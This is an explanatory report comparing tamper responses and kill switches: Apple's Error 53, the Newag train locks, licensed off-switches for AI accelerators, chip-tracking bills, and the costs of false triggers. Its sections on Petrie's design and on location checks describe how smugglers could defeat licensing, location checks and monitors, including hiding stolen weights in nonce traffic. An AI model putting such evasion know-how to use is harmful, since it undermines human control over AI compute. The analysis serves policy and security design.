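Apple first presented the shutdown as protection and then called it a mistake. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, because a factory test of the pairing could also catch a malicious sensor later.

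Apple released a revised version of iOS 9.2.1 that let owners restore phones disabled after repair, but left Touch ID off until an authorised technician repaired it. MacRumors' *Apple Releases Updated Version of iOS 9.2.1 to Fix Devices* (2016) added that phones with similar repairs in future would not be fully disabled. The threat came from an untrusted sensor, so it was enough for the phone to ignore the sensor and let the owner unlock it with a passcode. Apple kept the pairing between sensor and phone but stopped disabling the whole phone.

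Some customers suspected that Apple wanted to stop independent repairs. The Overspill's *Explaining the iPhone's #error53* (2016) argued against this, because independent shops could still replace batteries and screens. It also reported that these shops had learned to avoid Touch ID repairs and send customers to Apple. Apple's stores and authorised repairers could renew the pairing after changing a sensor, according to a company statement that iFixit reproduced. So Apple gained repair business from the design, whether or not it intended to.

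Owners also depended on Apple to get their phones working again. Until the revised software came out, most had to replace a disabled phone. Apple later offered to reimburse owners who had paid for out-of-warranty replacements. Apple's *If you see Error 53 when you update or restore your iPhone* still tells anyone who gets the error on later software to make sure their computer can reach Apple's servers.

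### The Australian penalty

In June 2018 an Australian court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million, or US$6.6 million according to *Australia Fines Apple Millions for Refusing To Repair Bricked iPhones* (Fleishman, 2018). The court penalized Apple for what the company told its customers, and did not rule that the check itself was unlawful.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018) describes an internal guideline in which Apple told staff that a phone was ineligible for service, even paid service, if an unauthorised repairer had replaced its display. Between February 2015 and February 2016, staff told at least 275 Australians with Error 53 that an outside repair meant they would get no free remedy. Apple's website gave the same impression for about two months. Apple admitted that this was misleading. The court declared that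 an outside repair does not, by itself, cancel consumers' guarantees under Australian law.

The judge found no evidence that Apple had knowingly broken the law, but he concluded that it seemed not to care whether its website was consistent with Australian consumer law. About 5,000 Australians had experienced Error 53, so the penalty came to roughly A$1,800 for each of them. Apple's net income in the year to September 2017 was over US$48 billion, a rate at which it would earn back the penalty in a little over an hour. The ACCC, the regulator that brought the case, also obtained an offer from Apple's Australian subsidiary to improve its staff training and information about customers' rights.

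The judgment partly settles who pays when a protective feature disables a legitimate customer's product. In Australia, at least, a manufacturer can't refuse a remedy merely because someone else has worked on the device.

### Trains that would not leave the workshop

Newag makes the Impuls, an electric train that several Polish regional operators use. In 2022 some of these trains would not start. The dispute began at SPS, an independent workshop that was servicing them for Lower Silesian Railways. Accounts of the order of events differ. Railway Technology reports that four trains failed before they went to SPS, whereas Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023) describes trains failing after service as early as 2021.

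According to RailTarget, SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of the immobile trains to tow it away, and the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in a similar way at a workshop in Szczecin. More than half the trains were out of service, so Lower Silesian Railways had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day.

Newag said at the time that a "safety system" had blocked the trains. RailTarget reports that 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. Newag then blamed interference with the system, which SPS denied. Railway Supply notes that similar failures occurred in West Pomerania in trains that had not yet gone for repair, which made it hard to blame the repairers.

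SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who analysed the trains' software and got the trains running again. The group's findings became public in December 2023. The researchers said they had found undocumented code that locked the trains under certain conditions. The table gives three of these conditions, as reported in *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, and *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, from Rollingstock World.

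| Reported condition for locking | Ordinary events that would also meet it |
|---|---|
| The train stands idle for too many days | A long repair, or a wait for spare parts |
| GPS places the train at an independent workshop | Any inspection or repair there |
| The train has travelled 1 million kilometres | Years of normal service |

None of these conditions detects a change to the train. A saboteur could alter the brakes in an afternoon at the operator's own depot without meeting any of them, while an honest workshop could meet two without touching the software. Apple's check at least tested for a key that a malicious sensor would lack. If the researchers are right, the train locks were nearly useless against tampering but effective at sending maintenance work back to the manufacturer. That would be strong circumstantial evidence of a commercial purpose, but it wouldn't prove who ordered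 the code or why.

### What Newag denies and what the courts have to decide

Newag denies that it programmed its trains to fail at other companies' workshops. The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag* reports that the company called the allegations slander and part of a "black PR" campaign by competitors. Newag also demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains, arguing that "hacked" trains might be unsafe. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* found that safety claim unsubstantiated.

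When the first lawsuit opened in Warsaw in August 2024, Newag admitted that the researchers had not modified the software in the trains' on-board controllers, according to mjd.id.au (2024), the site of a journalist who covers the case. This admission weakened the safety argument, although an operator should worry about unapproved changes to the software that controls a train.

Newag is suing SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector in two courts. It wants more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, partly for damage to its reputation. Neither court had ruled when Spider's Web reported on the suits in March 2026. Many security specialists regard the suits as an attempt to intimidate researchers. SPS was preparing its own claim for an apology and compensation for the trains' downtime. Poland's competition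 authority and prosecutors have also taken up the matter.

The copyright claim depends on whether the researchers' analysis was lawful. Spider's Web cites European Court of Justice rulings that allow reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from the finished product) for purposes such as correcting errors. Even a final judgment on that question might not settle the central allegation that Newag installed the locks.

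The case already shows how hard it is for an owner to check a manufacturer's security claim. Lower Silesian Railways had its trains and their documentation but needed outside specialists to produce an alternative explanation, and those specialists now face claims for millions of złoty. An owner with a similar problem might reasonably decide to pay the manufacturer instead.

### Component pairing for accelerators

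O'Gara and colleagues suggest a form of pairing for AI accelerators, in which parts would compare identifiers and would not work in combinations the manufacturer had not approved. One reason is that people already rebuild hardware to get around restrictions. In November 2023 there were reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Pairing could prevent this kind of conversion, but it could also block legitimate repairs, such as moving a working part from a dead board to a good one.

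How much pairing interferes with repair depends on which parts the manufacturer pairs. An accelerator contains separate processor and memory chips on a shared base, and data-centre staff don't normally take these apart. Pairing them would cause operators few problems, although it could stop specialist repairers from salvaging broken units.

Pairing whole accelerators with one another would cause more lockouts after repair. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", a group of accelerators that can exchange data at high speed only among themselves, which would limit the size of cluster somebody could build. Each chip would test for changes, such as modified firmware or an extra accelerator, and stop working if it found one. But operators routinely replace failed accelerators. At the 5 per cent annual failure rate assumed earlier for sealed racks, a cluster of 16,000 would need about 800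 replacements a year, or more than two a day. The rest of the set would detect each replacement as an unauthorised addition.

The set therefore needs a secure way to accept a replacement, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question. If operators could approve new members themselves, a smuggler could do the same and build a larger cluster. If only the manufacturer could approve them, every repair would depend on its cooperation, as Touch ID repairs depended on Apple's. A government with the power to approve replacements could also use it to control chips it had allowed to be exported.

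An operator could partly protect itself by insisting that the manufacturer disclose every condition that can stop the hardware and commit to approving replacements within a fixed time. iPhone owners and Lower Silesian Railways didn't have such terms. The manufacturer could also copy Apple's eventual fix by having the set reject an unfamiliar accelerator while the original ones keep running. The operator would then lose the use of only one accelerator, instead of the whole set, if a replacement were rejected by mistake.

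## Exported chips and the dispute over kill switches

Component pairing gives a manufacturer some control whenever an owner repairs a device, but an operating licence, like the one CNAS proposed, would give an outsider control for as long as the device is in use. Supporters want such licences mainly for exported AI chips, which smugglers can divert to countries where the United States restricts their sale.

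The most detailed design comes from James Petrie, one of flexHEG's designers. His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every accelerator. Each block does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data, but only while it has a recent licence. The chip would stop when licences failed to arrive, so a smuggler couldn't keep it running by taking it offline or shielding it. Either tactic could defeat an ordinary off switch, which works only if a signal reaches the chip.

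### Nonce, licence, allowance and countdown

Each security block repeats the following cycle independently of the others.

1. The block generates a nonce, a single-use random number like a key server's challenge, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensor.
2. If the licensor approves, it signs the nonce with a private key. The result is a licence that works only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
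4. The block subtracts one from the allowance each time it does its job, and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

Without the nonce, an owner could obtain one licence and use it forever. Petrie suggests 128-bit nonces, which are extremely unlikely to repeat. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10^-25.

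The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so an attacker who took the chip apart and read every circuit would learn nothing that helped forge a licence. Server processors are more exposed because they contain the secret attestation keys that researchers have extracted.

The countdown tracks how many times a block does its job, so the allowance lasts longer if the chip is idle. A block that does its job a billion times a second would need an allowance of 8.64 × 10^13 to run for a day. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip to carry it away can't use it again without new licences. Honest owners also need new licences after every restart.

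### Why the design uses thousands of blocks

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5 per cent. They would take up roughly the same share of the chip's area if the manufacturer packed them as densely as the other circuits. Petrie acknowledges that fitting in thousands of blocks could still complicate the layout.

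He designed the blocks mainly to withstand a secret project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips, or up to $100,000 a chip. The attackers might use a focused ion beam to rewire the blocks, but they would need to make thousands of edits on each chip without damaging nearby circuits. If each edit had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip in working order, the chance of completing 10,000 edits would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

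The number of blocks also creates a risk for honest owners, because Petrie's design makes every block essential. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 per cent of chips would have at least one failed block. Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

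Thousands of identical blocks would not help if someone broke the signature method. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including a block that uses no cryptography. This block and the licensor would share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain the 50 bits that the nonce selected. After seeing 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second. The attack would probably take less time, because an attacker could restart the block until the nonce selected mostly known bits.

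The design is a kill switch, but the blocks could also include a tamper response. A detector for voltage glitches would reset the allowance to zero if someone tried to disrupt the licence check.

Petrie's paper gives circuit estimates and an analysis of attacks, but no results from a test chip. New hardware would take years to reach data centres. He had earlier proposed a firmware version. Manufacturers could introduce it sooner, using security hardware already on the chips, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component.

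### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut networks

The licensor's own systems can fail as well. Petrie considers three such failures.

| Failure | Effect | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys every copy of the signing keys | All the chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places, certified security modules, guarded sites |
| Someone steals the keys | The thief can license any chip that accepts them | Require several parties to sign, use different keys for different batches of chips |
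| The network fails | Chips stop as their allowances run out | Licences that last for days, satellite links, carrying licences on storage devices |

Losing the keys does the most damage because the public key is part of the circuit, so the licensor can't replace it. Security modules would help prevent theft, but a false trigger in one could erase the keys. That would be a minor nuisance if the licensor had a backup, but otherwise it could disable every chip that relied on those keys.

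Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but licensing easier to interrupt. If five of seven governments have to sign, a thief needs five keys, but any three governments can halt every chip by refusing to sign. An accident that destroys three governments' keys would have the same effect.

Licences that last for days give operators time to restore a network connection, but they also let a smuggled chip run longer. WCM's renewal interval involves the same trade-off. A restart ends even a long licence, so if the power failed during a network outage, someone would have to deliver new licences by another route.

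Some data centres protect model weights by having no outside connection. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces would take about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip. A cluster of 10,000 chips that renewed daily would then send out 100 megabytes a day, not far below the 137 megabytes that RAND's SL4 example allows for a one-terabyte model. Nonces are random numbers, so a monitor would have difficulty telling them from encrypted weights that a thief had added to the traffic.

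### The first bills and China's reaction

Politicians were already arguing about such mechanisms when Petrie published his design in September 2025. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips after export and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting. He said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

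A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer arrives after t seconds, the chip can't be further away than

200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

If the chip answers the server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so he can only make the chip seem further away. The chip has to sign its answer, because otherwise he could leave another device near the server to reply in its place. A slow network can also make a chip seem too far away when nobody has moved it.

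Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cited two sources who said Alphabet already used similar technology to protect its own AI chips from theft. The article described stopping a chip from starting as much harder than locating it.

Eight lawmakers from both parties then introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have made manufacturers include a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that manufacturers would have to report credible information about diverted chips, and that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft. The study might recommend a way to disable chips,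 but the bill didn't require one.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The tracking proposal had therefore damaged confidence in existing chips before Congress had passed anything.

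### Nvidia's argument and the Clipper chip

Nvidia replied within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement that Export Compliance Daily (2025) covered on 7 August. The company said its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. It said that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems depend on its chips, so a mechanism that could disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

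NVIDIA's technical objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, while good security relies on several layers of protection so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system. NVIDIA also distinguishes a kill switch from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional software that the owner controls. It compares a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

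NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in. NVIDIA argues that this arrangement created weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, that researchers found fundamental flaws, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

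Clipper's best-known flaw let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that investigators needed to identify the key, because it was protected only by a 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. Clipper is good evidence that people distrust such mechanisms and look for ways around them, but Blaze's attack did not let a stranger disable anyone's equipment, which is what Nvidia fears.

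Clipper also put users' secrets at risk, because anyone who obtained the stored keys could read users' messages. Petrie's licensor would hold no customer secrets, so someone who stole its private key could license smuggled chips but couldn't read the data on them. The thief also couldn't use the key to turn a chip off, because a licence can only extend a chip's allowance. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy the keys, block the delivery of licences or take control of the licensor.

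Petrie's paper doesn't discuss Nvidia's statement, but his design addresses part of it. No single block on the chip controls whether the chip is locked, and requiring several parties to sign removes the danger of one stolen key. Every chip still depends on the licensing system as a whole. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong where it concerns a mass shutdown, which is all that would matter to the air-traffic controllers in its example, though it is weak where it concerns unlocking a chip.

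Supporters of the Chip Security Act can more easily reply that a location check can't turn anything off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the act would reveal where chips were but would not let anyone disable diverted ones. Most of Nvidia's statement concerns remote shutdown, so it has little bearing on a bill that only requires tracking.

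### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. The same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in November that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Foster sponsors the act, so he isn't a neutral source, but Nvidia was by then selling a product that did part of the job.

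That product is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that runs on a customer's servers and sends measurements to an Nvidia cloud service. It can read data from the chips but can't change anything on them. It also supports attestation on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which probably makes it easier for a dishonest operator to send false reports from Hopper chips.

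The act allows simpler alternatives to location signals. Newsroom America lists inspections of data centres and statements by companies. Infobae reports that signals are the hardest of these methods to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

Compulsory tracking could reduce sales even if it is feasible and inexpensive. Trade groups quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say it would discourage foreign customers and give more of the market to Chinese competitors. These groups represent the companies that would lose the sales, so they have an interest in predicting large losses. But the H20 episode shows that a foreign government may become suspicious even before tracking is compulsory.

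### The position in December 2026

Pressure on Nvidia increased in November, when its links with Megaspeed came under scrutiny. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the alleged smuggling of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

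CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the results will support audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing either.

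A smuggler could delete the program from a server, and the chips would keep running. Nvidia might notice that the reports had stopped and send an inspector, so the program can reveal tampering but not prevent it. Its introduction is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, but it weakens the distinction the company drew in 2025 between hardware controls and optional software, because neoclouds outside the United States can no longer decline the software.

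The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Nvidia's new openness to export limits as a notable shift. Congress was meanwhile preparing to require tracking by law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had already put the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill.

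On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final version of the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

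Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would revive the second half of his 2025 proposal and turn a tracking system into a kill switch. Its text is not yet public, so it is unclear who would issue the licences, how long they would last, or what would happen to a hospital's chips if the licensing service failed. How serious Nvidia's objections are depends on those details.

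### A sudden cut-off by legal order

A government can cut off users without special hardware, through a legal order to their supplier. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos and Fable models. The order had nothing to do with tampering, and customers who had followed every rule lost the models along with everyone else. Anyone who had built a product on them would have had to switch to another model or wait.

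The suspension supports the fear that access to American AI can end abruptly for reasons outside the customer's control. It also shows that governments can already cut off access to models that run on a supplier's servers. Chip licences would extend this power to hardware that customers own and operate. A customer who loses one hosted model can switch to another developer's, whereas a customer whose chips stop working loses every model that runs on them, including any it trained.

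Congress is considering a kill switch for models too. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

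### Which objections apply to a local tamper response

If a chip's enclosure erases its keys when somebody drills into it and accepts no outside commands, Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure mostly disappears, because the chip doesn't need a licensor's key or a network connection. But identical devices can still share a defect. If a manufacturer set the minimum temperature too high in one batch, a cold spell could trigger many of those enclosures at once. An attacker who learned to set off the sensors could also trigger them deliberately, but would usually have to get close to each device.

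The objection about sovereignty also becomes weaker, because a foreign government could run such chips indefinitely without permission from Washington or Nvidia. It would still have to accept the manufacturer's rule about opening the enclosure, and might depend on the manufacturer for repairs. Compulsory firmware updates would restore outside control if they could change what counted as tampering.

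Trust is harder to restore, because it depends on what buyers can check. A suspicious government could not tell from Nvidia's denials whether a chip had only a local response or also a hidden remote command. Lower Silesian Railways had similar difficulty checking Newag's claims about its trains. Petrie recommends that auditors examine the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Buyers could do this too if the manufacturer gave them the design to compare with the samples.

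Buyers will also care whom the tamper response protects. A bank chooses a security module that erases keys when tampered with because the module protects the bank's own keys, and an AI developer might pay extra for an enclosure that protects its weights. A response that enforces the exporter's conditions against the buyer is much less attractive to that buyer, even if it works without a network connection.

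The risk of government misuse comes mainly from licences, because a licensor could refuse renewals to one company or country as political pressure. With a purely local response, nobody can single out an owner after the sale, but a government could still order manufacturers to build in an unfair rule beforehand, such as one that treats an independent repair as an attack.

A local tamper response avoids these objections because it works without outside control, but that also makes it useless against most smuggling. A smuggler can sell a chip without opening it, and an intact chip works as well in Shenzhen as in Singapore. To enforce export rules, an outsider has to know where the chip is or be able to withhold permission to use it. A tamper response could help by preventing the smuggler from removing the location or licensing circuit. But it would then protect an outsider's control over the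 chip, so a buyer who objected to that control would have the same reasons to object to the tamper response.

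## The cost of false triggers compared

A buyer who accepts the purpose of a tamper response still has to consider the harm it will do when it fires by mistake. Causes of false triggers range from cold weather in transit ("Security modules that erase their keys") to a firmware update that a key server doesn't recognise ("Weights that decrypt only on approved hardware"). The harm depends mainly on what the response destroys, who can restore it, and who loses money in the meantime.

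| Case | What it detects | Response | Reversible? | Who can reverse it | Who bears a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank security module | Damage to the mesh, cold, excess voltage, radiation | Erases keys | The bank's keys, if backed up; IBM's device key, no | The bank's key custodians | The bank |
| Sealed accelerator (mostly proposed) | A breach of the enclosure, probes, sudden cooling | Erases keys or disables the chip | Erasure, with a spare key; disablement, usually not | Whoever holds the spare key | The chip's owner |
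| Key release after attestation | Unapproved software or hardware | Withholds the key | Yes, unless the only key is lost | The key server's operator | The customer running the model |
| Check on a deployed safeguard | Altered weights, or an altered or missing classifier | Stops the server | Yes | The developer | The service's users |
| Egress limit | Unusual outbound traffic | Closes the connection | Yes | The developer's security staff | The developer, and sometimes its users |
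| Model trained to fail | Weight changes typical of harmful fine-tuning | Lowers the model's general ability | Yes, by reloading the original | Anyone with the original file | The company that fine-tuned it, and its users |
| iPhones and Newag trains | A sensor without the factory key; for the trains, idle time, location or mileage | Disables the phone or train | Yes | Apple; Newag or outside specialists | Owners and passengers |
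| Licensed chip (proposed) | No valid licence | Stops the chip | Yes, if the signing keys survive | The licensor | The chip's owner |

The entries for the trains are based on the researchers' account, which Newag denies. For licensed chips, a false trigger means any shutdown of a chip whose owner has followed the rules.

Permanent loss of hardware is a normal risk only for security modules and for enclosures that disable the chip. But a reversible response can still be expensive if whoever it affects can't reverse it, as the operator of the Polish trains found.

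### False triggers in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Accelerator enclosures are too new to have a known false-trigger rate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes "infrequent false positives" in its list of design goals without setting a number. Suppose that each separately sealed chip has one false trigger per 1,000 years of operation. This rate is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would then have

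100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 false triggers a year

or one every 3.65 days.

The 2025 warning by O'Gara and colleagues about rare false alerts in large clusters applies here, but how much 100 false alerts a year would matter depends on how often training stops anyway. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. At that scale, they expect an ordinary failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. If every GPU has to stop and restart together, each failure halts training for up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training. Meta's new method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault, which raises the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

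One hundred false triggers would add about 0.3 per cent to those interruptions and, even with the older method, would stop training for about 17 hours a year in total. O'Gara and colleagues' warning becomes serious at higher rates. If one chip in ten had a false trigger each year, the fleet would have 10,000 false triggers, which would increase interruptions by about a third.

However, counting interruptions understates the harm of a false trigger if the response is permanent. Staff can fix some ordinary faults by restarting the server, but they have to replace a disabled chip.

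Now suppose the operator seals the chips in racks of 72, and each rack has the same false-trigger rate as a single chip did. There are about 1,389 racks, so the fleet averages 1.4 false triggers a year, each of which removes 72 chips. The expected loss is still 100 chips a year, but individual losses are rarer and larger. About a quarter of years would have no false triggers, while one year in six would have at least three and lose 216 chips or more.

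A large operator can absorb this variation more easily than a small one. A company with a single sealed rack has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing all its chips at once. If it seals the chips separately, it has a 7 per cent chance of losing at least one, but is very unlikely to lose many.

Sealing whole racks can reduce downtime, because the chips in a rack often work as a unit. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) examines this effect in a cluster of 32,000 GPUs that divides its work among groups of 64. One failed GPU can make its whole group unavailable, so when just over 0.1 per cent of the GPUs had failed, only 94 per cent of the cluster was available. With separately sealed chips, 100 false triggers a year could therefore disrupt up to 100 racks. Sealing each rack in a single enclosure would reduce that to 1.4 racks a year.

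This comparison favors racks by assuming that a rack's enclosure has no more false triggers than a chip's. A larger enclosure will probably need more sensors. If it had 72 times as many, each able to trigger the response alone, the fleet would again have 100 false triggers a year, and each would remove a whole rack. The operator would lose 7,200 chips a year instead of 100.

### When a response is worth its cost

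A designer has to decide in advance whether a suspicious reading justifies a response. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. C is the cost of responding when there is no attack, and L is the loss that the response prevents when there is one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, while ignoring the reading has an expected cost of pL. Responding is therefore cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C

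which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

To estimate p, suppose that somebody makes one real attempt on the fleet every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and that the fleet has 100 false triggers a year. Then

p = 0.1 / (100 + 0.1) ≈ 0.1%

so about one trigger in 1,000 is real. People tend to overlook how much the rarity of attacks matters here. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that this makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that detect intruders. In the example, a sensor that missed one real attack in ten would lower p only slightly, to 0.09 per cent. Cutting false triggers to ten a year would raise it to about 1 per cent.

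Suppose also that a successful theft would cost $1 billion. The table compares two responses, using assumed costs for each.

| Response | Cost of a false trigger (C) | Threshold, C / (C + L) | Justified when p is 0.1%? | Cost of 100 false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a key that has a backup | $50,000 | 0.005% | Yes | $5 million |
| Destroy a rack | $3 million | 0.3% | No | $300 million |

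The last column is a check on the result. One $1 billion theft every ten years costs an average of $100 million a year, so spending $5 million a year to prevent it is worthwhile, but spending $300 million a year is not.

The result for the rack depends heavily on the false-trigger rate. Destroying racks would break even at about 33 false triggers a year. At the 1.4 a year calculated earlier, p would be almost 7 per cent and destruction would easily pass the test. But it would still have to be better than erasing the key, which prevents the same loss at a sixtieth of the cost if the thief wants only the weights.

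These calculations assume that the sensor detects every real attack and that the response always works. If the response worked only half the time, the threshold for erasing the key would double to 0.01 per cent, still well below 0.1 per cent. In this example, erasure remains worthwhile until it fails in about 95 per cent of attacks. It also remains worthwhile if real attempts are as rare as about one in 200 years. The formula measures harm only in money and leaves out deterrence, which would make a reliable response more valuable.

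It also assumes that whoever chooses the response bears both C and L. This is roughly true of a bank, which loses the card if its security module fires by mistake and loses the keys if the module doesn't fire when it should. A manufacturer that disables a customer's device may bear little of C. If it counts only its own costs, the threshold falls towards zero, and it will disable devices on very weak evidence. An exporter's licensing scheme could create the same incentive, as well as raising the political objections covered in "Exported chips and the dispute over kill switches". Refunds or penalties for wrongful shutdowns would shift some of C back to whoever sets the rule.

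### One bad update

The fleet arithmetic assumes false triggers are independent, but a software update can reach every device at once. An update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread damage this way on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike regularly sends new detection rules to its Falcon program, which monitors customers' computers for signs of intrusion.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to new rules that referred to 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules and CrowdStrike's tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never needed to read it. When a new rule required a particular value, the program tried to read past the end of its list of inputs in memory, and Windows crashed.

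The CrowdStrike update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

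Falcon crashed rather than mistakenly detecting an attack, so this wasn't strictly a false trigger, but an update to a tamper sensor could fail just as widely. If a faulty temperature threshold reached the fleet of 100,000 accelerators and triggered the response in 10 per cent of them, the operator would have 10,000 false triggers in a day. That is as many as it would otherwise expect in a century, so even one such update every 100 years would double the long-run average rate of false triggers.

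The average also doesn't reflect how hard it is to recover from many false triggers at once. Staff can deal with one erased key every few days, but 10,000 at once could overwhelm them, and a manufacturer may not have 10,000 spare chips. Owners could repair the machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed, but they would have needed new processors if a tamper response had burned out the old ones.

CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger ones, and watches for problems before each step. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them. If an accelerator maker sent the faulty threshold to 1 per cent of the fleet first, it would affect about 100 chips instead of 10,000. But a security fix released this way would also take longer to reach the other 99 per cent, and attackers can exploit any delay. CrowdStrike designed its rapid updates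 to keep up with new attacks.

### Triggering a response on purpose

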